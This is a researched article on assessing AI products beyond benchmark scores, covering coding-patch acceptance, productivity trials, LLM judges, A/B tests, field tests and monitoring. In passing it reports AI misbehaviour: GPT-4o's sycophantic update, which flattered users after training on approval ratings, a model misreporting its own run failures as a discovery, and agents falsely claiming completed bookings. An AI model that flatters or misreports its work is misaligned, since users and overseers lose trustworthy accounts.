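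This trial is also a poor basis for forecasting the success of a medical chatbot today. The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced the three they tested. A newer model may ask better questions and give one clear recommendation instead of a list. The researchers expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but think it unclear whether users would benefit. The participants were also acting out scenarios, so they could not report a symptom that the scenario left out, and they had less reason to be careful than somebody in pain.

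Medical training doesn't necessarily close the gap. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and in both cases did worse than the AI alone.

### Would the project accept the patch?

SWE-bench Verified counts a patch as a success if it passes the tests. In a working software project, a maintainer must also approve the patch before it goes into the code. In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared the two standards. It recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects to review 296 patches by five AI models. The maintainers either accepted each patch or requested changes, and METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written it.

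Maintainers can be strict or inconsistent, so a rejection doesn't prove that a patch is worse than what the project normally accepts. METR therefore mixed in 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had accepted at the time. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR divided every model's acceptance rate by that figure:

adjusted acceptance = acceptance / 0.68.

A model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%, because its patches were accepted half as often as the human programmers' patches. The test scores need no adjustment because all the human fixes pass the tests.

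On average, the models' test scores were 34.9 points higher than their acceptance rates before the adjustment and 24.2 points higher after it. Those two gaps are enough to work out the averages themselves. If T is the average test score and A the average acceptance rate, then

T − A = 34.9 and T − A/0.68 = 24.2,

so A is about 22.7% and T about 57.6%. The adjusted acceptance rate is 33.4%. Somebody who took the test score to be the share of issues a model could fix to the project's satisfaction would be overestimating it by about 70%.

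The human baseline is uncertain, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. The 68% rate comes from 47 patches, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 81%. The adjusted gap would still be large at either end, at about 16 points with the lower baseline and 30 with the higher. The adjustment also assumes that maintainers' strictness leads them to reject the same share of good AI patches as good human ones, and that they never accept a bad patch by mistake. If they sometimes do, the models' adjusted scores are too high.

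Some of the rejected patches were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, which a maintainer could probably fix in minutes. Others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the reported fault despite passing the tests. METR also asked how close each patch was to being acceptable. When it counted any patch more than 80% of the way to acceptable as a success, the models still scored only about half as high as they did on the tests, so strictness about minor flaws doesn't explain the gap.

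Each model had one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally read the maintainer's comments and try again. METR thinks better prompting and a chance to revise could solve many of the problems, and it does not present the gap as a limit on what the models can do. The maintainers were also reviewing old issues without the automated checks they normally rely on. However, METR told them to overlook missing tests, which helped the models.

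METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the benchmark's tests. This could underrate the models, since OpenAI found that correct solutions fail some of the tests. However, when maintainers reviewed a small set of failed patches, they found a wrongly rejected patch for only one of 27 issues. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and a current model might produce much cleaner code.

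### Experienced developers with and without AI

A patch that needs more work may still save time if finishing it is quicker than starting from scratch. METR had tested this a year earlier. In early 2025 the best models could resolve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified issues by themselves, so it was reasonable to expect them to speed programmers up.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) report the opposite in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin toss decided whether the developer could use AI for each task. When they could use AI, most chose Cursor, a code editor with an AI agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

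The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, while outside experts in economics and machine learning predicted cuts of 39% and 38%. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. Afterwards, the developers still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%. A company that surveys its staff to find out whether a product saves time could easily get the wrong answer.

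Other experiments had found large gains. Becker and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Peng and colleagues in which AI sped programmers up by 56%. That experiment used an older AI, so a better model can't explain the different result. The work was also different. Peng's participants wrote a very basic web server, a small job that resembles a great deal of code in models' training data, while METR's developers were changing projects they already knew extremely well, which had strict standards and averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Fewer than half of METR's developers had used Cursor before.

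Results also depend on how productivity is measured. Earlier studies in real workplaces found gains of 14% to 51% by counting lines of code, commits or pull requests. AI can raise those counts without finishing any work sooner, for instance by writing longer code or splitting one change into several. Becker and colleagues avoided this problem by defining the tasks before deciding which ones allowed AI.

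METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones took part. METR (2026) reports that the results are hard to use.

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Developers who returned | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the new intervals include zero, but the bigger problem is that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One said they avoided any issue that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

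A trial can greatly understate the time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks where it helps most. In a hypothetical case, a developer has eight tasks that each take 10 hours without AI and 9 with it, and two that each take 20 hours without AI and 2 with it. AI would cut the total from 120 hours to 76, a saving of 37%. If the developer submits only the first eight tasks, the trial measures a saving of 10%.

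METR thinks AI probably speeds these developers up now, and by more than its figures suggest, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much. It had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put some people off, and developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

### Much more code, a little more software

Even if AI tools do save coding time, the people who use the software may benefit little. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub as they adopted three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all three.

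| What the developers produced | Amount compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases, the versions of the software that developers package for people to use, rose by only 30%.

Demirer and colleagues explain this with a bottleneck. AI writes code quickly, but people still have to review it, decide what to include and prepare the release. Economists describe how well one input can replace another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, and the researchers estimate it at 0.25 here, which means that more code is a poor replacement for human effort. In a simplified version with one stage and equal weights, output Y depends on the amount of code X and human effort H as

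Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

When X and H are both 1, output is 1. If X rises to 2.8 and H stays the same, output rises to 1.24, and even an infinite X would raise it only to 1.26. Once code is plentiful, a better coding model adds almost nothing to output unless it also takes over some of the reviewing and releasing, or people find faster ways to do that work.

The researchers also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, clearly in some marketplaces but hardly at all in SourceForge. However, total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or good apps may need longer to gain users, and the data can't show which explanation is right.

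Releases are an imperfect measure of benefit because a developer may use AI to make each release better, and much commercial software never appears on a public marketplace. The comparison is also observational, so developers who adopted AI may have been about to get busier anyway, although the researchers found no sign of this in the weeks before adoption. More pull requests might satisfy a company that wants its bugs fixed faster, but using a coding score to forecast how much more software a company will ship requires accounting for all the stages that the model leaves to people.

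### Stronger models and faster work

Scores carry some information about usefulness. The effects Demirer and colleagues measured grew with each generation of tools and followed the launches of major models. In METR's study, maintainers accepted more patches from later models, though acceptance seems to have risen about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores.

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) tested the connection in an experiment with over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Participants did tasks from their own professions, such as evaluating a vendor's contract or analysing a test of two versions of a web page. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average. Merali randomly assigned participants one of 13 models or none. Those with a model worked faster, and expert graders gave their work an average of 3.91 out of 7, compared with 3.32 for work done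 without one.

Participants finished about 8% sooner for each year later that a model was released, which is 2 minutes on a 25-minute task. Merali attributes a little over half of this gain to the use of more computing in training, but the estimate for computing alone was not statistically significant.

Merali compared models by release date and computing power, not by benchmark score. Scores have risen with both, so the experiment supports the claim that usefulness rises along with scores. But the improvements differ greatly in size. An 8% annual saving compounds to 22% over three years, while the best published score on SWE-bench tasks rose from about 2% to about 81% in less than three years, partly because the Verified subset had fewer faulty tasks. Consulting and bug-fixing are different jobs, but nobody could have worked out one improvement from the other.

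Merali also had the models do the analytical tasks alone, and the same kind of expert grader rated the quality of their work.

| Who did the work | Average grade out of 7 |
|---|---|
| People without AI | 3.52 |
| Weaker models alone | about 3.3 to 3.7 |
| Strongest models alone | about 5 to 6 |
| People with a model, weak or strong | about 4.35 |

The models' own work improved steadily with more training compute, but the work of people using them did not. People improved on a weak model's work, but with a strong model, they produced much worse work than the model did alone. A benchmark that tested only the models would have ranked them correctly by the quality of their own answers, but it would have been useless for predicting the quality of the work people produced with them.

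Merali concludes that participants made excellent drafts worse. Another possibility is that they never received excellent drafts. A model working alone had the full task, but participants may have described only part of it to the model, as people did in the Oxford trial. Laziness is a less likely explanation, since a grade of 5 or more doubled a participant's pay. A product that helps people describe the whole task might get better results from the same model.

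Stronger models sometimes improve quality as well as speed. In an earlier paper with the same main title, Merali (2024) had 300 professional translators complete 1,800 tasks. With models trained on ten times as much computing, they worked 12.3% faster and their grades rose by 0.18 standard deviations. The gains were four times as large for less skilled translators. Stronger models saved time in both experiments but improved quality only in this one, so a buyer can't assume that a better model will have the same effect on every kind of work.

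Merali's consultants gained much less on tasks that involved other software, such as making a chart in a spreadsheet program and emailing it. They had only a plain chatbot with limited access to tools, so a current agent might help far more.

### When 65% is still a failure

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested more recent models on jobs that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. They marked the work against the requirements they would apply to a colleague. The best two of six models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but every piece of work was either unusable or would have needed revision.

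Some of the mistakes were serious. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important discovery about the models. Fable 5.1 made a chart too crowded to read easily, even though it had many examples of Epoch's style to follow.

A model can score fairly well and still produce almost no usable work. If a task has ten requirements and a model meets each with an independent probability of 65%, it meets all ten only about 1% of the time (0.65¹⁰). At 95% per requirement, it meets all ten about 60% of the time. Real requirements are not independent, but the pattern is similar. The average score can improve for a long time while staff still have to correct everything, and then, within a short period, they may become able to hand over many tasks to the model.

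Every task failed partly because of how Epoch chose the tasks. It had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If an organisation removes each task as soon as a model can do it, the remaining tasks will always look out of reach. The removed task is good evidence that progress on benchmarks eventually leads to improvements in real work.

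In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested newer models, including the two that led the Epoch Capabilities Index. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. This is a demanding test from a single organisation, and work that needs correcting can still be useful. But Epoch could not tell from a model's top position on a general index whether it could hand over its own work to that model.

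### Choosing a model for one job

The same index did better at identifying the strongest models. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra and Fable 5.1 were also the top two on Epoch's own tasks, so a buyer who used the index to shortlist models for that work would have included both.

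Astra ranks above Fable 5.1 overall, but Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164 on software engineering benchmarks. Those benchmarks suggest that Fable 5.1 is the better choice for a company that wants a coding model. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics.

Even when a benchmark tests the right job, it may rank models differently from the people who have to use the models' work. METR used its maintainers' decisions to estimate each model's "time horizon", the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a person.

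| Model, from oldest to newest | Horizon by the tests | Horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranks first by both the tests and the maintainers' judgment. GPT-5 ranks second by the tests but level with the oldest model in the maintainers' judgment, and METR found its code quality substantially worse than the Anthropic models'. The order in the middle of the table is unreliable because SWE-bench tasks are too similar in length to give precise estimates. METR considers only the overall gap between the two columns well established.

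A different model ranked first at each stage of the Oxford trial. When the models were given the scenarios directly, Llama 3 did best, naming a relevant condition 99.2% of the time, compared with 94.7% for GPT-4o and 90.8% for Command R+. In conversation with participants, Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition most often, at 73.2%, followed by Llama 3 at 67.0% and GPT-4o at 65.7%. But people using GPT-4o listed more relevant conditions in their final answers than people using the other two models, and those using Command R+ listed the fewest. Many of these differences are small enough to be chance, so the trial doesn't establish which model is best for patients. A hospital that chose Llama 3 only because of its 99.2% score would have had no good reason to expect its patients to do better with it.

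## How can the quality of a product be assessed?

To find out how well a product works, its makers have to test the whole product on the work that users bring to it. Their methods can range from reading old conversations to tracking what happens to thousands of customers. Methods closer to real use generally take longer and expose more people to mistakes, so it makes sense to start with the quicker, safer ones. *Your AI Product Needs Evals* (Husain, 2024) recommends automated checks after every code change, regular reviews by people and models, and live experiments only after significant changes.

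Husain is a consultant who worked on Lucy, the software company Rechat's AI assistant for estate agents. Lucy improved quickly while its makers were adjusting the prompt, then stopped improving. Fixing one fault kept causing others, and the team had little besides its own impressions to judge whether Lucy was getting better overall.

### Reading transcripts

The makers of the refund assistant could begin by reading its transcripts. A transcript records the whole conversation, including the model's searches and tool use, so it often shows where a request went wrong. If the success rate fell, the team would know only that something had broken, but a few transcripts might show that the assistant kept finding last year's refund policy. Husain marks each conversation good or bad, because finer ratings are harder to manage, and suggests reading transcripts until the reader learns nothing new.

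Reading a random sample of transcripts is a good way to find common faults. If a fault occurs in 2% of conversations, the chance that 100 random transcripts include at least one example is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. If it occurs in one conversation in a thousand, the chance is only 10%. Complaints can reveal rarer faults, but only those that customers notice. If the assistant wrongly refuses a request, the customer may believe the refusal was correct and never complain.

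Transcripts can also mislead, because the model writes part of them. In its guide to evaluating agents, Anthropic points out that an agent may report a flight as booked when the database contains no reservation. Someone checking the refund assistant would likewise need the payment records to see that it had paid a customer twice.

### Tests built from the product's own cases

A team can turn each failure it finds into a test and run that test after every change. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 tasks based on real failures, which is enough early on because each change tends to have a large effect. Rechat has hundreds of tests for Lucy. The tests for its property search cover requests that match one listing, several listings and no listings. Another test fails any reply that contains the long ID codes from Rechat's database, which users should never see.

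A product with no users yet has no failures from real use to base tests on, so Husain has a language model invent requests. One prompt for Rechat produced instructions such as adding a contact called John Smith, each with a follow-up question about the same person. The test passes only if the database then returns exactly one contact. Invented requests are only guesses about what users will ask, and Husain suggests refining them by letting a small group use the product early.

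Tests like these have a big advantage over public benchmarks because they evaluate the product in question on the relevant kind of work. But they are still fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules, so they can go wrong in the same ways as public benchmarks.

The test cases may not represent real requests. Suppose refunds on bundled items make up 2% of requests but 20% of the test set, because they have caused trouble. If the assistant handles 90% of ordinary requests and 50% of bundles, it scores 82% on the test set but succeeds on 89% of real requests. The team can correct for this by weighting each type of request by its share of real traffic, if it knows the shares.

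A one-sided test set can lead developers to make a product worse. When Anthropic built tests for Claude's web search, it included questions that need a search, such as the weather, and questions that don't, such as who founded Apple. With only the first kind, a model that searched for everything would have got full marks. Similarly, an assistant that paid every refund claim would get full marks on a test set containing only valid claims.

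Teams can also overfit, which means adjusting the product to the test cases without improving it on others. If they rewrite the prompt until all 50 test cases pass, they have shown only that the product can handle those 50. With so few cases, luck can also make one of several equally good prompts look a few points better than the rest. The remedy, as with a benchmark's test set, is to hold some cases back for checking a finished version. Held-back cases lose their value once the team starts making changes in response to them, but the team can replace them with the new requests that customers send every day.

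Faulty grading is as much a danger in product assessments as in public benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the benchmark CORE-Bench, whose grader rejected "96.12" because it required "96.124991…". After Anthropic fixed this and other faults and switched to a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%. Anthropic advises writing a reference solution for every task and using only tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict. If a strong model fails a task in all of many attempts, the task is probably broken.

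Anthropic also recommends running each case several times. An assistant with a 75% chance of handling a case correctly will get it right three times in a row only 42% of the time (0.75³). The lower figure may matter more for a product that deals with customers, because they expect it to work every time.

### Simulated users

Developers often test a customer service assistant by having a second model play the customer, because a test with one message and one reply can't show how the assistant copes when a customer changes their story halfway through. The second model might play a frustrated buyer who wants to return half of a set, and talk to the assistant until they settle the request or reach a limit. Graders can then check whether the payment system recorded the right refund, how many messages the conversation took, and whether the assistant's tone was suitable.

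A company can test its product on thousands of rude or confused simulated customers at little cost and without giving any real person a bad reply. However, simulated customers may not behave like real ones. In the Oxford trial, simulated patients did much better than real participants, and their results poorly predicted which cases people would find hard. A company that has some real conversations can check its simulation against them, for instance by comparing how often real and simulated customers forget to give an order number.

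The grade for a simulated conversation also depends on whose interests the grader puts first. In one test, Claude Opus 4.5 handled a flight booking and found a loophole in the airline's policy. The test recorded a failure. Anthropic considers the result better for the customer than the expected one, but an airline might well consider it a failure.

### Experts whose standards change

Experts can judge things that a program can't, such as whether an explanation would make sense to an anxious customer. Their time is expensive, though, and their standards may shift as they work.

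In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) studied nine people who build products with language models. Most worked on a prompt that picked out the names of people, companies and other entities in 100 tweets. They graded the results good or bad while a program called EvalGen generated automatic tests and chose those that best matched their grades. The participants needed criteria to grade the results, but they discovered their criteria by grading, which Shankar and colleagues call "criteria drift".

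For example, two participants began by failing any result that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing more results, they wanted to accept those in which most of the entities were proper nouns. One of them also twice failed a result only to be consistent with earlier grades. Participants also disagreed about hashtags. One wanted the program to ignore "#Nike", while another wanted it to extract "Nike" without the symbol. Both got the same automatic test, which looked for the symbol and so suited only the second participant.

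Criteria drift can distort a comparison between two versions of a product. If reviewers grade all of version A's replies first and are more lenient by the time they reach version B, then B will look better even if it is the same. Shuffling the replies and hiding which version produced them prevents this. Reviewers can also regrade early replies once their standards have settled. Their standards may have changed because they learned what matters by looking at real results, so the change is not necessarily a mistake. The study was small and used a task invented for it, so professionals with established standards, such as accountants checking tax returns, may drift less.

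### Model judges

Experts can't read every conversation, so companies often use a model judge, a language model that grades the product's replies. A judge can process thousands of transcripts overnight, but it makes mistakes. Shankar and colleagues cite evidence that models choosing the best of several answers can consistently favour answers in certain positions, and that small changes in formatting can affect their responses. The length and style of an answer may also influence a judge. Researchers once announced that GPT-4 could ace MIT's exams in electrical engineering and computer science. Critics debunked the result within hours, partly because the researchers had relied on GPT-4 to grade its own answers.

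Some of these problems have simple remedies. Testers can show the judge a pair of answers in both orders and count a win only if it picks the same answer both times. Anthropic recommends a separate judge for each quality being graded, with clear criteria and permission to answer "Unknown". Husain had a colleague grade 25 to 50 examples at a time, then rewrote the judge's prompt until its verdicts were close enough to the colleague's.

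The percentage of verdicts on which the judge and the expert agree can be misleading. If 95% of replies are good, a judge that passes everything will agree with the expert 95% of the time and never catch a bad reply. Separate measures of the share of good replies the judge passes and the share of bad replies it rejects are more informative.

### Correcting a judge's pass rate

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use those two rates to correct a judge's results. Let θ be the true share of good answers, q₁ the share of good answers that the judge passes, and q₀ the share of bad answers that it rejects. The judge passes most of the good answers and some of the bad ones, so its pass rate is

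p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1).

Suppose a judge passes 80% of the refund assistant's replies, and earlier checks by people showed that it passes 95% of good replies and rejects 60% of bad ones. The true rate is then

(0.80 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.40/0.55 = 0.727,

or about 73%. In 1,000 replies, 727 would be good and 273 bad. The judge would pass 691 of the good ones and 109 of the bad ones, which makes 800.

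An imperfect judge also makes improvements look smaller. If the assistant's true rate rose from 73% to 95%, this judge's pass rate would rise only from 80% to 92%. The judge's pass rate is too high when the true rate is below about 89% and too low when the true rate is above that.

The denominator, 0.55, is the rate at which the judge passes good replies minus the rate at which it passes bad ones. Dividing by it makes any error in the pass rate 1.8 times as large. If the judge passed 55% of good replies and 45% of bad ones, errors would become ten times as large. If it passed both kinds equally often, the denominator would be zero and the formula could not be used.

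The rates of 95% and 60% are also estimates. If people graded m₁ good replies and m₀ bad ones to obtain them, and the judge then graded n new replies, the standard error of the corrected rate is approximately

√[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₁ + q₀ − 1).

With 1,000 new replies and 100 human-graded replies of each kind, the standard error of the corrected estimate is 4.4 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 64% to 81%. The uncorrected interval, from 77.5% to 82.5%, is much narrower but doesn't contain the corrected estimate. Having the judge grade a million more replies would narrow the corrected interval only from ±8.7 points to ±7.4, because the uncertainty about the judge would remain.

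In this example the company would do better without the judge. If people graded 200 randomly chosen replies and the company reported that result, the interval would be about ±6 points. Lee and colleagues show that a judge equally good at recognising good and bad answers must be right more than about 85% of the time before its corrected result can be more precise than the same number of human grades. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was good enough, although stronger models such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

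The correction also assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on the new replies as on those that people checked. Suppose a new version of the assistant writes longer, more confident replies, and the judge now rejects only 40% of the bad ones. The share of good replies is still 73%, but the pass rate rises from 80% to 85.5%. Applying the old correction gives an estimate of 83% good replies. The company would think quality had risen by 10 points when it hadn't changed, a larger error than the 5.5-point rise in the uncorrected pass rate.

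*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports large differences of this kind in practice. When one judge graded answers to biology questions, the denominator was 0.38 for answers by the model Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B. A comparison that used one correction for both models could appear to show clearly that the worse model was better. Fiedler recommends checking the judge separately on each model's answers. He also finds that PPI++, which starts from the human grades and uses the judge only to adjust them, works better when the judge is weak. With either method, the company needs new human grades when the product changes, which reduces the savings from using a judge.

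### A/B tests

In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to different versions of a product and compares the outcomes. Apart from chance, the groups differ only in the version they get, so a large difference in outcomes is good evidence that the version caused it. The company also sees how real customers behave instead of having to guess.

The main practical difficulty is the number of users. Suppose the assistant resolves 70% of cases and its makers hope that a new version will resolve 72%. They accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. These choices correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard errors. With p₁ and p₂ as the two rates, each version needs

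n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

= 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.2016) / 0.0004,

or about 8,000 users. With 5,000 conversations a day, each from a different customer, the test would take just over three days. An improvement of one point would take four times as many users, about 33,000 for each version. A small company might never have enough customers to detect it.

An A/B test shows which version did better but often not why, so the team may have to go back to the transcripts. The result can also be misleading if the test measures the wrong outcome. If the shop counts a case as resolved when the customer doesn't write again within a week, customers who give up count the same as customers who get their money. A version could then win the test because it led more customers to give up.

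### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI ran into a similar problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, reinforced their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

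Before the update's release, OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but their concerns were mostly about its tone and style. Researchers at OpenAI had been discussing the risk of flattery for some time, but none of the tests required for release measured it. OpenAI weighed the testers' concerns against the positive results and decided to release the update.

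The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and patterns of use. In the update, OpenAI had also added the thumbs ratings to the model's training signals, so training rewarded some of the same approval that the test measured. This is an example of Goodhart's law. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

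A user's rating of a single reply is a proxy for quality, just as a benchmark score is. Someone told that their bad business plan is brilliant may click thumbs-up at once and find out months later that the advice was poor. Ratings can be a fair guide when users can immediately see whether a reply is right, as with a working spreadsheet formula, but they are a weak guide to advice whose results come later. Ratings alone are therefore not enough to assess a product that gives both kinds of help.

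A/B tests could still have helped if OpenAI had measured something else, such as how often reviewers found flattery in a sample of each version's replies. The episode also doesn't show that experts' hunches should always prevail, because this hunch is famous for having proved right, and OpenAI has not reported how many other updates felt slightly off to somebody and turned out fine. OpenAI did decide to give such concerns more weight. It said it would block a release over behaviour problems even when A/B tests looked good, add tests for sycophancy, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.

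### Field tests

In a field test, people use the product for a realistic purpose, and researchers can measure what the product's own records leave out. In one trial, for instance, METR measured how long programmers took to complete whole tasks with and without AI.

NIST (2025) compared field testing with other methods in a pilot programme called ARIA. It sent each AI application a short list of fixed prompts, asked some people to try to make the application break its rules (red teaming), and had others use it for an everyday purpose (field testing). Trained annotators then assessed the conversations. The table gives three example results on a scale from 0 to 10, where higher scores mean more risk.

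| Application | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 3.52 | 3.06 |
| Television guide that avoids spoilers | 2.29 | 3.75 | 3.58 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.74 | 3.56 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications with one another because they did different jobs. But the risk score for the same application also differed between kinds of test. The travel planner's score was four times as high in field testing as with fixed prompts, while the meal planner's was a little over half as high. There were only five fixed prompts about travel and eight about meals, so a few unusual ones could have a large effect. The meal prompts included one from somebody with coeliac disease and one asking for hamburgers as raw as possible. The annotators also answered somewhat different questions in each kind of test, so small differences in the table mean little.

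The field testers' opinions didn't always match the annotators' assessments. The testers' answers gave the meal planner a risk score of 2.03, well below the annotators' 3.56, and the television guide a score of 5.00, well above the annotators' 3.58. Users know best whether a reply was what they wanted, but they can't report a mistake that they don't recognise.

### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah is assessing a medical product while patients use it. In a 2026 pilot, an AI system from Doctronic renews prescriptions for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that 192 drugs are eligible. Physicians check every renewal at first, and the checks loosen as evidence accumulates.

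Accounts of the review stages in Utah's prescription renewal pilot differ. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* says that physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. The law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes a review of the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, followed by random checks of about 10%. The difference matters because 250 patients spread over 192 drugs would average little more than one per drug, far too few to find a problem with any particular medicine.

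Staged review limits the harm an unsafe system can do early on, but it can't establish that serious errors are very rare. If physicians find no serious errors in 250 cases, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, because at that rate there would be a 5% chance of seeing none. After 1,250 cases without a serious error, the rate could still be about 1 in 400. Random checks would then find some errors, but if the system made ten harmful renewals, a 10% sample would miss all ten about a third of the time (0.9¹⁰).

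Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported results from the first five months, while the pilot was still in its first stage. The AI's decisions generally matched the physicians', but the sample was small, and the physicians work with Doctronic, which has an interest in the outcome. The state has begun its own review.

Even an independent finding that the AI agrees with physicians would not show whether patients benefit. Washington Examiner's *Utah allows AI to renew medical prescriptions* reports that the state plans to assess this more directly by considering whether patients get and take their medicine on time, as well as access, satisfaction, safety, efficiency and cost. Good results would support wider use of AI for routine renewals, but would provide little evidence about whether AI can diagnose a new illness or choose a first prescription.

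### Monitoring after release

A product can get worse after passing every test, because its users, its data or the model underneath it may change. Monitoring is the only way to catch this, and companies are still working out how to do it. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for NIST, lists monitoring problems gathered from 87 papers and three workshops. About 200 outside experts attended the workshops, as well as staff from more than ten federal agencies.

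The lack of an answer key is one of the hardest problems in assessing a live product. The refund assistant's records show what it paid each customer, but somebody has to check the policy and the order to know whether the amount was right. These checks are slow and expensive, so the company may rely on signs such as complaints, repeated messages and requests to speak to a person. If these become more common, the assistant may have got worse, or customers may just be asking harder questions, for example after Christmas.

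User feedback is easy to collect but comes from an unrepresentative minority of users. One workshop participant told Rao and colleagues that people would probably ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy. Suppose an assistant fails in 250 of 5,000 conversations a day, and that 20% of the customers it fails click thumbs-down, while 2% of the others click thumbs-up. The company receives 50 bad ratings and 95 good ones, so only 66% of the ratings are good, although the assistant succeeded in 95% of conversations. If customers' rating habits stay the same, a sudden rise in bad ratings is still a useful warning.

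Reading live conversations gives a clearer picture of a product's quality, and each new failure can become a test case, but it may intrude on customers' privacy. Anthropic recommends combining several methods so that one can catch what another misses, which works only if they miss different problems. OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about its GPT-4o update, and two of them did not reveal its flattery.

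### What remains unsettled

Testing can't decide what counts as quality. A customer using a shop's AI assistant may want a generous refund, the shop may want to pay no more than it owes, and a regulator may care most about whether the assistant states the customer's legal rights correctly. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledges that one default personality can't suit all of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week at the time. NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (August 2026) leaves the choice to each organisation and gives a four-stage method for designing an assessment around the organisation's own objectives.

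People who agree on the goals may still disagree about which outcomes to count and when. Utah could find that its pilot gets medicine to patients sooner and at lower cost but causes slightly more prescribing errors. Deciding whether that is a success requires judging how many avoided delays are worth one extra error. Companies are also unlikely to wait long enough to see some effects, such as whether people who rely on an assistant for personal advice make better decisions.

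Rare harms are difficult to measure. Suppose a new version doubles the rate of a serious error from 1 in 10,000 users to 2 in 10,000. An A/B test with the same significance and power as before would need about 235,000 users for each version. With 5,000 new users a day, that would take about three months, and some users would be harmed during the test. Companies can look for such errors sooner by testing the product in dangerous situations. This shows whether the product can fail in a certain way, but not how often it will.

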